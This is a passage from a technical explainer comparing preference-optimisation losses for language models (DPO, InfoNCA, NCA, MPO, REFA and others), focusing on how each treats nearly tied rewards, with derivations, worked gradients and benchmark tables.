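| Llama-3.1-8B | SimPO | 26.7 → 25.5 | +1.1 → +3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 26.3 → 26.1 | −3.3 → −3.4 |
| OLMo-7B | SimPO | 5.2 → 8.7 | −0.7 → −4.8 |

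With DPO, the penalty improved both measures for all three models. The largest relative gain in win rate was 15 per cent, for Llama, which is less than the gain of over 20 per cent stated in the paper's abstract. With SimPO, the penalty improved one measure but worsened the other for Llama and OLMo, and had no useful effect for Mistral.

The same paper gives a reason why DPO can improve a model's answers while making the preferred responses less probable. Im and colleagues found that most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in a response typically dropped by about 10. A few unlikely tokens account for much of the decline, and the penalty acts mainly on those. The penalty contains no reward, so a pair scored 9.0 and 8.8 is still treated the same as one scored 9.0 and 3.0. It also puts no limit on the margin, because the preferred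 response can take nearly all of the pair's probability while the total stays fixed.

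## InfoNCA: training towards a softmax of the rewards

Unlike the losses described so far, InfoNCA uses the scores themselves. It applies a softmax to the scores of the responses to a prompt and trains the model to reproduce the resulting distribution, so a gap of 0.2 and a gap of 6 lead to different targets. Chen and colleagues proposed it in their 2024 paper on noise contrastive alignment, mainly to avoid discarding data. To use DPO on a reward dataset, developers usually kept the best response to each prompt, paired it with a random other one, and threw away the remaining responses and all the scores. The name comes from InfoNCE, an older loss that trains a network to pick out a true example from a set of decoys.

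### Guessing which response came from the better model

The derivation starts from a guessing game. Let π* be the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, with α as the strength of the penalty:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/α) / Z

Draw one response from π* and K − 1 responses from the reference policy, then shuffle them. Which of the K came from π*? If it was response i, the probability of drawing this particular set is

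π*(y_i) × Π_{j≠i} π_ref(y_j) = (π*(y_i) / π_ref(y_i)) × Π_j π_ref(y_j)

The last product is the same whichever response is the answer, and every position is equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule therefore leaves only the ratios:

p_i = (π*(y_i) / π_ref(y_i)) / Σ_j (π*(y_j) / π_ref(y_j)) = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

Z and the reference probabilities cancel, so the best possible guess is the softmax of the rewards at temperature α. At α = 1, responses with rewards 9.0, 8.8, 6.0 and 3.0 have probabilities of 0.534, 0.438, 0.027 and 0.001.

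The model in training makes its own guess in the same way. Write s_i for the implicit reward of response i, β log(π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)). The model's share for that response is

q_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions:

L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

A response's share measures how far the model has moved from the reference policy towards that response, compared with the others. It is not the probability of producing the response. Training starts from the reference policy, so all K shares are initially 1/K, even if some of the responses are unlikely.

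The game assumes that the decoys come from the reference policy, but real datasets often collect responses from many different models. The optimum is the same wherever the responses came from, provided the model is flexible enough to match the target in every group.

DPO is the limiting case with two responses and a temperature that approaches zero. As α shrinks, the target share of the better response goes to 1 and that of the other to 0. The loss becomes

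−log [exp(s_w) / (exp(s_w) + exp(s_l))] = −log σ(s_w − s_l)

which is the DPO loss, because s_w − s_l is the margin. For 9.0 against 8.8, the target share of the better response is 0.55 at α = 1, but at α = 0.01 it falls short of 1 by only about two parts in a billion. Only an exact tie keeps its target of one half at every temperature.

### The pushes on four responses

The gradient is simple. Since the target shares add up to one, the loss equals log Σ_j exp(s_j) − Σ_i p_i s_i, and its derivative with respect to s_i is q_i − p_i, the model's share minus the target share. By the chain rule,

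∇L = β Σ_i (q_i − p_i) ∇ log π(y_i)

Training moves against the gradient, so each response gets a push of p_i − q_i. The push is upward if the response is below its target share and downward if it is above, and the pushes in a group add up to zero. With two responses and a hard label, the push on the winner is 1 − σ(m), the same weight as in DPO.

| Reward | Target share, α = 1 | First push, α = 1 | First push, α = 0.1 | First push, α → 0 |
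|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.534 | +0.284 | +0.631 | +0.750 |
| 8.8 | 0.438 | +0.188 | −0.131 | −0.250 |
| 6.0 | 0.027 | −0.223 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| 3.0 | 0.001 | −0.249 | −0.250 | −0.250 |

At α = 1 both near-tied responses rise at first, because both have target shares above 0.25. Early in training, the loss mostly separates the two good responses from the two bad ones. The 8.8 response's target share drops below 0.25 once α is below about 0.18, so at α = 0.1 that response falls from the first step. In the hard-label limit, the loss pushes the 8.8 response down exactly as hard as the 3.0 response.

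The direction also depends on the rest of the group. If the 9.0 and 8.8 responses are the only two, their first pushes at α = 1 are +0.05 and −0.05, a tenth the size of DPO's. If a fifth response with a reward of 10.0 is added to the original four, the pushes on the near-tied pair shrink to +0.018 and −0.022, so one rises and the other falls.

The pushes change during training. Suppose the model has reached shares of 0.45, 0.45, 0.07 and 0.03. The 9.0 response still gets a push of +0.084, but the 8.8 response now gets −0.012 because its share is above its target. A near-tied response's share can therefore rise at first and then fall slightly. In a real network the responses also share parameters, so a response's probability may not move in the direction of its own push, as the experiments on likelihood displacement showed.

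### Where the training stops

The pushes vanish when every model share equals its target share. This requires

s_i = r_i/α + C

with the same constant C for all responses to the prompt. The implicit rewards of the top two then differ by 0.2/α. Dividing by β gives the difference between the logarithms of their ratios to the reference policy, 0.2/(αβ). At α = 1 and β = 0.1 this is 2, as it is for the KL-regularised optimum with a penalty of 0.1. In general, the product αβ acts as the penalty, and either number can make the final policy sharper.

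Chen and colleagues write that the loss reaches 0 at this optimum, which is not right for a soft target. Cross-entropy is the sum of the target's entropy and the KL divergence from the target to the model, and training can remove only the divergence. In the example at α = 1, the loss starts at log 4 = 1.39 and cannot go below 0.80. With the near-tied pair alone, it starts at 0.693 and cannot go below 0.688, so a loss curve for near-tied pairs would look almost flat even if training had worked perfectly.

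The method's defenders want that improvement to be small, because a 0.2-point difference is weak evidence that one response is better. If the scores are noisy and the true order is the reverse, the target of 0.55 should have been 0.45, a much smaller mistake than a hard label of 1 that should have been 0. InfoNCA also has a finite optimal margin. It reduces the margin between the two responses once it exceeds 0.2/α, whereas DPO with one label per pair always rewards a larger one. Finally, InfoNCA uses every score in the group, including those of the bad responses.

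Chen and colleagues add that their derivation needs no Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model of how people choose. It does, however, require the size of reward differences to be meaningful. Two scorers with the same opinions would produce different targets if one used only the top of the scale and the other spread marks from 0 to 10.

Critics object that a distribution target leaves some probability on bad responses by design. Another weakness is that the target fixes only the differences between implicit rewards and leaves the constant C free, so all four responses, including the best one, can become less probable while the loss improves.

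### NCA: a separate question for each response

NCA, the second method in the same paper, removes the free constant by changing the game. Toss a fair coin and draw one response, from π* if it lands heads and from the reference policy if it lands tails. Given the response and its reward, the probability that it came from π* is

π*(y) / (π_ref(y) + π*(y)) = exp(r(y)/α) / (Z + exp(r(y)/α))

There are no other candidates to compare with, so Z no longer cancels. The model's guess is σ(s), which treats π_ref(y) exp(s) as a complete probability with nothing left to normalise. In practice the loss for a group of K responses is

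L = −Σ_i [p_i log σ(s_i) + (1/K) log σ(−s_i)]

The first term raises each response's implicit reward with weight p_i, the response's softmax share, and the second lowers every implicit reward with weight 1/K. At the start of training, the net push is (p_i − 1/K)/2, half of InfoNCA's, so the implicit rewards of both near-tied responses again rise at first when α = 1.

Setting the slope for one response to zero gives σ(s_i)/σ(−s_i) = K p_i, and therefore

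s_i = log(K p_i)

For the four responses at α = 1, NCA's optimal implicit rewards are +0.76, +0.56, −2.24 and −5.24. The top two still differ by 0.2, so NCA separates a near-tied pair no more sharply than InfoNCA does, but it also fixes the pair's absolute values. Both good responses should become more probable than they were under the reference policy, and both bad ones less probable. The best response always has an optimal implicit reward of at least zero, since its share cannot be below 1/K.

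If the near-tied pair is the whole group, the optimal values are +0.095 and −0.105, so the model hardly changes. If all rewards in a group are equal, every optimal value is zero and the model should leave the probabilities of those responses unchanged. InfoNCA's gradient is also zero in that case when training starts, but its loss would not penalise the responses for later losing probability together.

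The "absolute" levels depend on which responses are in the group. Adding a response with a reward of 10.0 lowers the optimal implicit reward of the 9.0 response from +0.76 to +0.09 and that of the 8.8 response from +0.56 to −0.11. This happens because the sample average of the exponentiated rewards replaces Z, and one excellent response raises that average a lot.

With hard labels, the protection covers only the winner. For a pair, the winner's share is 1 and K is 2, so its implicit reward settles at log 2, or 0.69, while the loser's has no lower limit. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes this asymmetry in its account of the pairwise loss. Only the soft weights prevent a loser with a score of 8.8 from facing the same unlimited downward pressure as one with a score of 3.0.

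Chen and colleagues print a sample that shows what can go wrong with near ties. The prompt asked whether one sentence implied another, and both responses in the dataset answered that it was not possible to tell. The preferred response scored 8.0 and claimed 95 per cent confidence, while the other scored 7.5, repeated the question first and claimed 90 per cent. After training, the NCA model gave the preferred response word for word. The DPO model's response, a longer explanation of why one could not tell, scored 3.0. The researchers chose to print a few examples, so this one does not show how common the problem is.

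Because NCA handles each response separately, it also makes training easier to analyse. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, adopted it for this reason when they trained models on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. If the model gives probability c to the right classification of a response, the push is 1 − c and the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the push changes as the model moves, is c(1 − c). Wu and colleagues kept the pairs with the most squared push per unit of curvature, which are mainly those that the model gets confidently wrong. The discarded pairs caused sudden jumps in the gradient in 21 per cent of the steps that included them, against 5 per cent for the kept pairs. A near-tied pair under NCA should stay close to an implicit reward of zero, where this curvature is highest, so their rule would tend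 to drop it. They did not test near ties, however, because each of their pairs contained one correct and one incorrect solution.

### The comparison with DPO, KTO and IPO

Chen and colleagues presented their results at NeurIPS 2024. In their main test, they used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. They trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts. Each prompt has four responses from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored each response from 0 to 10.

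InfoNCA and NCA used all four scored responses to each prompt. DPO and IPO used the usual pairs of the best response and a random other one. KTO, a loss that classifies responses as desirable or undesirable, also used preference data. Of two further DPO runs, one used three pairs per prompt and the other used all six possible pairs. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers on MT-bench, which scores them out of ten, and AlpacaEval, which measures wins against an older OpenAI model.

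| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Wins against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.93 | – |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.62 | – |
| DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA had the highest score on both benchmarks, and NCA won the most direct comparisons with DPO. The differences between methods were small compared with the improvement from all of them. DPO with three pairs also did slightly better than InfoNCA in direct comparisons, so some of the benefit may come from training on more responses. The KL divergence from the starting model was 0.53 for DPO, 0.47 for InfoNCA and 0.39 for NCA, so the benefit did not come from moving further from that model.

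These results reveal little about near ties because the temperature was so low. The experiments used α = 0.01 by default, with scores on a ten-point scale. At that setting, a score gap of 0.2 makes the better response's target share about 500 million times the other's. An earlier version of the paper treats 0.01 as "infinitely small", so that InfoNCA with two responses matches DPO. In effect, InfoNCA was learning to pick the best of four responses, and the target was soft only for exact ties. The comparison supports using all the responses at once, but it does not show that graded targets beat hard ones. In the paper's trials of other temperatures, α mattered much less than β.

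When Chen and colleagues dropped the reference policy from the implicit reward and used β log π(y) alone, InfoNCA's MT-bench score fell from 7.63 to 4.65, far below the untrained model's, and NCA's fell from 7.52 to 5.82. Adding a supervised training term raised the scores to 7.15 for InfoNCA and 6.88 for NCA.

NCA's clearest advantage was in stability. It preserved the probability of preferred responses, which fell under DPO. During the search over settings for the earlier version of the paper, models trained with InfoNCA often produced repetitive text, while those trained with NCA did not. The failures occurred at random, and small changes to the learning rate could remove them. In separate experiments on preference pairs, with models including the larger Mixtral-8x7B, NCA also did better than DPO at mathematics and programming. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the preserved probability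 of preferred responses. That is plausible for tasks where a correct solution is hard to replace, since a single wrong step may make a similar response worthless.

### Removing the reference policy from the target

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) aims at the same kind of distribution but learns it from comparisons alone. It treats the model's own probabilities as the worths in Luce's rule, so the model's preference for y_1 over y_2 is π(y_1)/(π(y_1) + π(y_2)). Its basic loss for a labelled pair adds an exponent:

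−(1/α) log [π(w)^α / (π(w)^α + π(l)^α)]

If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of d, the expected loss is lowest when the model's preference equals the true win rate, which means α log(π(y_1)/π(y_2)) = d. The ratio of the two probabilities is then exp(d/α), and over all responses the optimum is a softmax of the rewards at temperature α.

This target applies to the probabilities themselves, not to their change from the reference policy. For a reward gap of 0.2 at α = 1, the better response should be 1.22 times as probable as the other, whatever their starting ratio. In the earlier example of two 300-token responses, the reference policy made the worse one 2.6 × 10¹² times as probable. InfoNCA with α = β = 1 would reduce that ratio by a factor of 1.22. The loss above would train the policy to reverse the order of the two responses, which is a drastic change for so slight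 a preference.

A separate KL penalty restrains such changes. It covers any response the model might generate, not only those in the dataset, so training must regularly generate new text to estimate it. In a test with Llama2-7B on the AlpacaFarm preference data, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the basic version had a win rate of 60.8 per cent against the model before preference training. A version that gave less weight to pairs of improbable responses reached 61.6 per cent, compared with 59.2 for DPO, 58.6 for IPO and 58.5 for KTO. Each figure is the best from several epochs. Replacing the penalty with ones computed on the dataset lowered the basic version's win rate to between 54.1 and 59.9 per cent, so the penalty may account for much of the lead.

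### Estimating the normaliser

NCA classifies each response. Another way to fix absolute levels is to predict them by regression, as Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, do. Their method, reward partition optimisation (RPO), takes the logarithm of the optimal policy and penalises the squared distance from it:

½ [log(π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)) − r_i/τ + log Ẑ]², with Ẑ = Σ_j π_ref(y_j) exp(r_j/τ)

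where the sum runs over the candidates for the prompt. The purpose is to avoid training a second network to estimate the normaliser, as an earlier method called DRO does. For a near-tied pair, the targets differ by 0.2/τ, and a mistake in Ẑ shifts both by the same amount. The ratio between the two responses is therefore safe from errors in the normaliser, although their overall level is not.

The level of the target probabilities is a problem in the formula as printed, because Z should sum over every possible response but Ẑ sums only over the candidates. The candidates' target probabilities therefore add up to one, which leaves no probability for any other response. With a single candidate, the reward cancels and the target probability is 1, whether the response is good or bad.

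Faye and colleagues trained six models, ranging from 77 million to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. With GPT-4o as the judge, RPO won 81 to 93 per cent of comparisons against supervised training, KTO and DRO on prompts from the same dataset. On four outside benchmarks, its win rate against DRO was only 50 to 60 per cent. Leaving out the normaliser lowered RPO's win rate against supervised training by one to five points.

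In one check, they kept only a quarter of the candidates, which is one per prompt if the original number was four. The rewards should then have no effect under the printed formula. GPT-4o still preferred the result to supervised training in 78 to 86 per cent of cases, compared with 81 to 89 per cent for the full method. Unless the code differs from the formula, most of the improvement on this test did not depend on reward gaps.

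### Changing the distance to the target

Cross-entropy is one way to measure how far the model's shares are from the target. *APO* (Wang, 2025) replaces it with the α-divergence, a family of such measures (α here is not a temperature). The family ranges from the KL divergence that InfoNCA minimises, which penalises the model heavily for giving too little probability to any response in the target, to the reverse KL divergence, which penalises it less for missing some good responses and more for giving probability to responses that have little in the target. *APO* starts near the InfoNCA end, so that the model covers all good answers, and moves towards the reverse KL divergence when the model is both confident and improving.

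All members of the family are zero only when the two distributions agree, so for a near-tied pair the choice among them affects how training approaches the target but not the target itself. To set the target, Wang subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and takes a softmax, so whether two rewards count as similar depends on the rest of the group. The four example rewards have a standard deviation of 2.44, which lowers the top two target shares to 0.43 and 0.40 and raises the others to 0.13 and 0.04. If the group contains only the 9.0 and 8.8 responses, the standard deviation is 0.1 and their target shares are 0.88 and 0.12.

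Wang also measures each change from the previous version of the model instead of a fixed reference policy, which removes the finite optimum. With Wang's settings, fully matching the target for the four responses would multiply the ratio of the top two by 1.07. The next round starts from the new ratio, so a hundred such rounds with similar groups would multiply it by about 700. InfoNCA's fixed reference policy prevents small preferences from building up in this way.

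In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B on school-level mathematics, three versions of the method, a softmax cross-entropy baseline and GSPO (a reinforcement learning method) all ended with average rewards of about 0.6 to 0.7. Pushing the divergence too far towards the reverse end made the model lose variety without a clear gain. Answers in this test were scored as either right or wrong, so the rewards had exact ties and large gaps but no near ties.

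### Near ties as a source of variety

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* that "trajectories with similar rewards receive similar probabilities". A trajectory is the full series of random steps that produces one image, or all the actions in one complete attempt at a robot task. Their method, Uni-TMPO, trains image generators and robot controllers rather than language models, but the mathematics is the same. The target is a softmax of standardised rewards within a group of samples, and the update weights each sample by its target share minus the model's share. The model's shares come from its own probabilities, as in *Soft Preference Optimization*, and a group whose rewards are all equal produces no update.

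Ma and colleagues favour the method because it separates near ties only slightly. In one experiment, a simulated robot could reach its goal by going left or right around a wall. Success made up 90 per cent of the reward and path efficiency 10 per cent, so the shorter left route scored slightly higher. With ordinary reward maximisation, 95 per cent of successful runs went left, compared with 55 per cent with Uni-TMPO. When the researchers blocked the left route, only the Uni-TMPO robot still reached the goal. A real robot that could place a block on either of two targets behaved similarly, though the evidence comes from only a handful of runs.

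Uni-TMPO also did better in broader tests. On tasks that the robots had not trained on, its average success rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the strongest reward-maximising methods. With the image model FLUX.1-dev, it scored 0.954 on a test of whether pictures matched their descriptions, against 0.946 for Flow-GRPO, a reward-maximising method, and its pictures were more varied. The wall experiment also showed a drawback, since 45 per cent of the successful runs took the longer route while both routes were open.

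## MPO and REFA: exponential weights and contrasts between sets

An older way of using the reward is to train on every sampled response and give the good ones more weight. For responses y_i to one prompt, the loss is

L = −Σ_i exp(A_i/τ) log π(y_i)

where A_i is either the reward itself or the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the prompt's average. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression for robot control in 2007, and Xue Bin Peng and colleagues developed the advantage-weighted form in 2019. Both amount to ordinary supervised training with a weight on each example.

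The four example rewards of 9.0, 8.8, 6.0 and 3.0 have a mean of 6.7. With this mean as the baseline and τ = 1, the weights are exp(2.3) = 9.97, exp(2.1) = 8.17, 0.50 and 0.02. The ratio between the first two is exp(0.2) = 1.22, which does not depend on the baseline. A softmax gives the same ratio, although this loss has no normaliser. If the responses come from the reference policy, the KL-regularised optimum with β = τ maximises the weighted log-likelihood.

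Exponential weights can become so large that a few examples dominate an update, so implementations usually cap them. The cap can remove the difference between two similarly rewarded responses. At τ = 0.5 the top two weights would be 99 and 67, but with a cap of 20 both become 20. In this example the same happens at any temperature below about 0.7, so a developer who lowers the temperature past that point to separate the pair gives both responses equal weight.

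All the weights are positive, so the loss also trains the model, slightly, to imitate the response scored 3.0. That response loses probability only because others gain it, whereas losses that contrast good responses with bad ones lower its probability directly.

### Accepted and rejected sets

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *SWEPO*, the first version of their paper on multi-preference optimisation (MPO), extended DPO from pairs to sets. Responses that score above the prompt's mean form the accepted set, and the rest form the rejected set. If s_i is the implicit reward of response i, the MPO loss is

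L = −log [Σ_accepted exp(s_i) / Σ_all exp(s_j)]

The fraction is the accepted set's combined share, Q. With one response on each side, this is the DPO loss.

Let q_i be the share of response i. Differentiating the loss gives each rejected response a downward push of q_i and each accepted response an upward push of q_i(1 − Q)/Q. When training starts, all four example responses have a share of 0.25, so the two accepted responses get +0.25 each and the two rejected ones get −0.25 each. The loss depends only on the accepted set's total share, so it is the same however that total is divided between the 9.0 and 8.8 responses. MPO therefore treats a near tie as an exact tie if both responses are on the same side of the mean, whereas DPO with a hard label treats it as a certain win.

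The argument for using sets is that the incidental attributes of individual responses average out. A single good response may happen to be long or unusually polite, and the model may learn those attributes along with what makes the response good. Gupta and colleagues prove that the expected error in such an attribute shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k when there are k accepted responses, assuming independent samples and a model flexible enough to fit them. Two near-tied good responses would then cut the bound on the error by 29 per cent compared with one. In their experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, results improved steadily as the number of responses per prompt rose from two to eight.

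### Weighting by distance from the mean

The weighted version, W-MPO, adds a term to each implicit reward inside the exponential:

s_i + α |r_i − r̄|

where r̄ is the mean reward for the prompt. Here a larger α means stronger weighting, the reverse of its role in InfoNCA. The idea is that unusually good and unusually bad responses are the most informative. Some descriptions of the method leave out the absolute value, so that the term is negative for responses below the mean. The difference is large, as the first pushes on the four responses show.

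| Reward | Distance from mean | MPO | W-MPO, absolute, α = 1 | W-MPO, signed, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | +2.3 | +0.250 | +0.385 | +0.015 |
| 8.8 | +2.1 | +0.250 | +0.315 | +0.013 |
| 6.0 | −0.7 | −0.250 | −0.033 | −0.027 |
| 3.0 | −3.7 | −0.250 | −0.667 | −0.001 |

(The pushes are the gradients with their signs reversed.)

With absolute distances, the worst response gets 95 per cent of the downward push. The near-tied pair barely separates, because its two pushes differ by the same factor of exp(0.2) as before. With signed distances, training barely moves any of the responses. Subtracting 3.7 from the worst response's score affects the loss as if the model had already learned to avoid that response, so the response that most needs correcting gets the smallest push.

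The MPO paper uses the absolute distance in its main text and the signed one in an appendix. The experiments used the absolute distance, as the printed loss code shows. The same group's next paper, *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024), describes a signed weight but also reports that squaring the distance, which removes the sign, often worked best. A third paper, *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025), again prints the signed form.

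For a single pair, the absolute weights have no effect. The two responses are always equally far from their mean, so the weights cancel and W-MPO becomes DPO, whether the rewards are 9.0 and 8.8 or 9.0 and 3.0. The signed form would turn the loss into −log σ(m + α × gap), where m is the margin and gap is the difference in reward. At α = 1, the gradient with respect to m would start with a magnitude of 0.45 for the near tie and 0.002 for the clear win. This is backwards if the aim is to learn most from clear differences.

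In a larger group, W-MPO's slight preference for the 9.0 response grows during training. The push on an accepted response is proportional to exp(s_i), so the response with the higher s_i gets the larger push. If the implicit rewards could move freely, the 9.0 response would reach an implicit reward of 2 when the 8.8 response was at 1.23. The margin would then be 0.77 and still growing, whereas InfoNCA's would stop at 0.2. The final margin under W-MPO therefore depends on the length of training as well as the rewards.

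The weights in the experiments were probably much milder than those in the table. The code divides the rewards by α and then multiplies the weight by β. Gupta and colleagues recommend α = 10 in one place and α = 0.1 in another. These are the same setting if the first multiplies the rewards and the second divides them. At β = 0.01, each point of distance would then add 0.1 to the exponent, and the first pushes would be +0.254, +0.249, −0.214 and −0.289.

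In a test of other settings, the win rate of a Mistral model fell from 20.3 to 14.4 per cent at α = 0.01. The paper attributes this to compressed differences between rewards, but nearly equal weights should reproduce ordinary MPO, which scored 18.4. The printed code divides the rewards by 0.01, which stretches them a hundredfold and, at β = 0.01, produces exactly the α = 1 column of the table. If the code is right, strong weighting lowered the win rate.

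### A near tie on either side of the mean

Splitting at the mean creates a new problem, because it can separate responses with nearly equal rewards. Suppose the rewards are 9.0, 6.1, 5.9 and 3.0. Their mean is 6.0, so the response scored 6.1 is accepted and the one scored 5.9 is rejected.

| Reward | MPO | W-MPO, absolute, α = 1 | InfoNCA, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | +0.250 | +0.474 | +0.657 |
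| 6.1 | +0.250 | +0.026 | −0.200 |
| 5.9 | −0.250 | −0.026 | −0.209 |
| 3.0 | −0.250 | −0.474 | −0.248 |

MPO pushes the 6.1 response up as hard as the 9.0 response, and the 5.9 response down as hard as the 3.0 response. InfoNCA pushes both middle responses down by nearly the same amount, which better fits their similar rewards.

The labels of the middle pair also depend on the other two scores. If the best response had scored 9.5, the mean would have been 6.125 and both middle responses would have been rejected. If it had scored 8.5, both would have been accepted. Half a point of noise in one score can therefore reverse the training signal for a different response.

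Here the weighting does help, since W-MPO reduces the difference between the two middle pushes from 0.5 to 0.05. *SWEPO* also allowed weights equal to the distance from the mean or the square of that distance, both of which are zero at the mean. An exponential weight never drops below 1, so it can reduce a borderline response's relative influence but cannot eliminate it.

The protection is also temporary. Gupta and colleagues show that the loss reaches its minimum only as the probability of every rejected response approaches zero. The weights change how training approaches that minimum, but not the minimum itself. Once the 3.0 response's implicit reward has fallen 2.9 further than the 5.9 response's, the loss pushes both down equally. At the minimum, a gap of 0.2 across the mean determines whether a response can keep any probability, while a gap of 2.9 within the accepted set makes no difference.

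Leaving out the middle of the group avoids some of this. When Gupta and colleagues trained models on their own outputs, they sampled five responses per prompt, accepted the top two, rejected the bottom two and dropped the third. This ensures a gap in rank between the two sets, but their rewards can still be close because five samples from one model can all score within half a point of each other.

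*AMPO* chooses more selectively from a larger sample, accepting only the best response and offering three ways to pick the rejected ones. The simplest takes the lowest-scoring responses, which normally leaves a near-tied runner-up out of the loss. Another groups the responses by meaning and rejects the lowest-scoring one in each group, so an 8.8 response unlike all the others could be rejected in favour of one scored 9.0. The third assumes that suppressing one response also suppresses similar ones, so it looks for rejected responses that are similar to as many poor answers as possible.

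### REFA: the same contrast without a reference policy

REFA, short for reference-free alignment, keeps the two sets but replaces the implicit reward with β times the average log-probability per token. Its main loss, REFA-Dynamic, is

L = −log [Σ_accepted exp(s_i) / (Σ_accepted exp(s_i) + γ Σ_rejected exp(s_j))] + R

The number γ, usually between 2 and 4, gives extra weight to the rejected set. The weighted version, W-REFA, adds to each score a multiple of the distance from the mean.

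The term R controls length. Models tend to be more confident per token in longer texts, as Gupta and colleagues found with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. They argue that a model can therefore reduce a loss based on averages by shortening bad responses, which lowers their average. R discourages this by penalising the probability of the token that ends a response, in proportion to how much shorter the response is than the longest one in its group. Their proof treats length as something that training can change, but the responses in a dataset are fixed, so any shortening would have to appear later, in what the model generates.

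For near ties, dropping the reference policy matters more than the length term. In MPO all the scores start at zero, but in REFA they start at values set by the model's own probabilities. The push on an accepted response is still proportional to exp(s_i). If each token of the 8.8 response is on average 10 per cent more probable than each token of the 9.0 response, then the 8.8 response gets a push 1.1³ = 1.33 times as large at β = 3, the setting for Mistral, and 2.6 times as large at β = 10, the setting for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. REFA-Dynamic can therefore widen a near tie in favour of the response the model already found more likely, even if that response is slightly worse.

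### The objection to distribution targets

*REFA* presents its loss as a remedy for weaknesses in InfoNCA. Gupta and colleagues mainly object that InfoNCA's softmax target gives every response a positive share, so the optimum keeps some probability on undesirable ones. They add that each term of the loss pushes up the probability of the response it covers, however bad that response is.

The second point is true of each term alone but not of their sum. The total push, which *REFA* derives, raises a bad response only if the model's share for it is below the target. At the start of ordinary InfoNCA training, all shares are equal, so this happens only if the response's target is above average. In a version without a reference policy, the starting shares may be very uneven, so a bad response can be raised even if its target is below average.

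At the optimum, a response's share relative to the best one is exp(−gap/temperature), which shrinks quickly as the gap grows. In the running example, the target share of the 3.0 response is 0.107 at temperature 5, 0.0013 at temperature 1 and less than 10⁻²⁶ at temperature 0.1. At Chen and colleagues' default of 0.01, it is effectively zero.

A low β makes the final policy sharper still. Even at temperature 5, with β = 0.1, the ratio of the 9.0 response's probability to the 3.0 response's is about 160,000 times as large at the optimum as under the reference policy. The objection therefore matters only when the temperature and β are both high, or when the rewards are close. When two good responses are nearly tied, a developer normally wants to keep probability on both.

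Good responses do compete with one another under InfoNCA, as Gupta and colleagues also complain, but the competition is mild at first, since the 9.0 and 8.8 responses both rise at temperature 1. Only this competition sets the ratio between them. MPO removes it by having no target for that ratio.

### Results on off-policy data

The researchers tested both methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The off-policy runs started from versions trained to follow instructions on the UltraChat dataset, and used UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. The on-policy runs started from the instruction-tuned versions and used responses that these models wrote themselves, scored by a Skywork reward model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

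| Loss | Mistral, off-policy | Llama, off-policy | Mistral, on-policy | Llama, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 15.9 | – | – |
| MPO, best against the rest | 15.2 | 17.3 | – | – |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 49.0 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 20.1 | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
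| InfoNCA in REFA's form | 20.4 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 42.8 |
| REFA, best against the rest | 20.4 | 25.5 | 33.1 | 49.6 |
| REFA-Dynamic | 22.8 | 25.6 | 32.5 | 49.7 |
| W-REFA | 24.6 | 26.6 | – | – |

The "best against the rest" rows are the most relevant to near ties, because those losses reject a runner-up scored 8.8 along with the bad responses. Accepting every response above the mean instead improved MPO's win rate by 3.2 points for Mistral and 1.1 for Llama. In REFA, the same change added 2.4 points for Mistral off-policy, made almost no difference in the two Llama columns, and lowered the result for Mistral on-policy by 0.6 points. So accepting good runners-up helps somewhat, but not consistently.

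Weighting raised the off-policy win rate in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 1.9 points. It had no consistent effect on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical questions. W-MPO scored 12.8 for Mistral and 18.5 for Llama, compared with 13.2 and 18.4 for MPO and 12.7 and 18.5 for DPO. W-REFA scored higher than REFA-Dynamic for Mistral (16.6 against 15.7) but lower for Llama (23.7 against 25.4).

The cleanest test of the objection to distribution targets is within REFA, where the InfoNCA version also has no reference policy. REFA-Dynamic beat it in every column, by 2.3 to 6.9 points. How far this result applies to softmax targets in general depends on their temperature, which is unclear. *REFA* lists α = 0.01 for the off-policy runs. Its formula multiplies the rewards by α, which would give the four example responses nearly equal target shares, from 0.256 down to 0.241. If α divides the rewards,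 as in Chen and colleagues' paper, almost the whole target goes to the best response. Multiplying would make InfoNCA a weak baseline, while dividing would leave almost no probability on bad responses, so the objection would hardly apply.

### Weighting and noisy rewards on-policy

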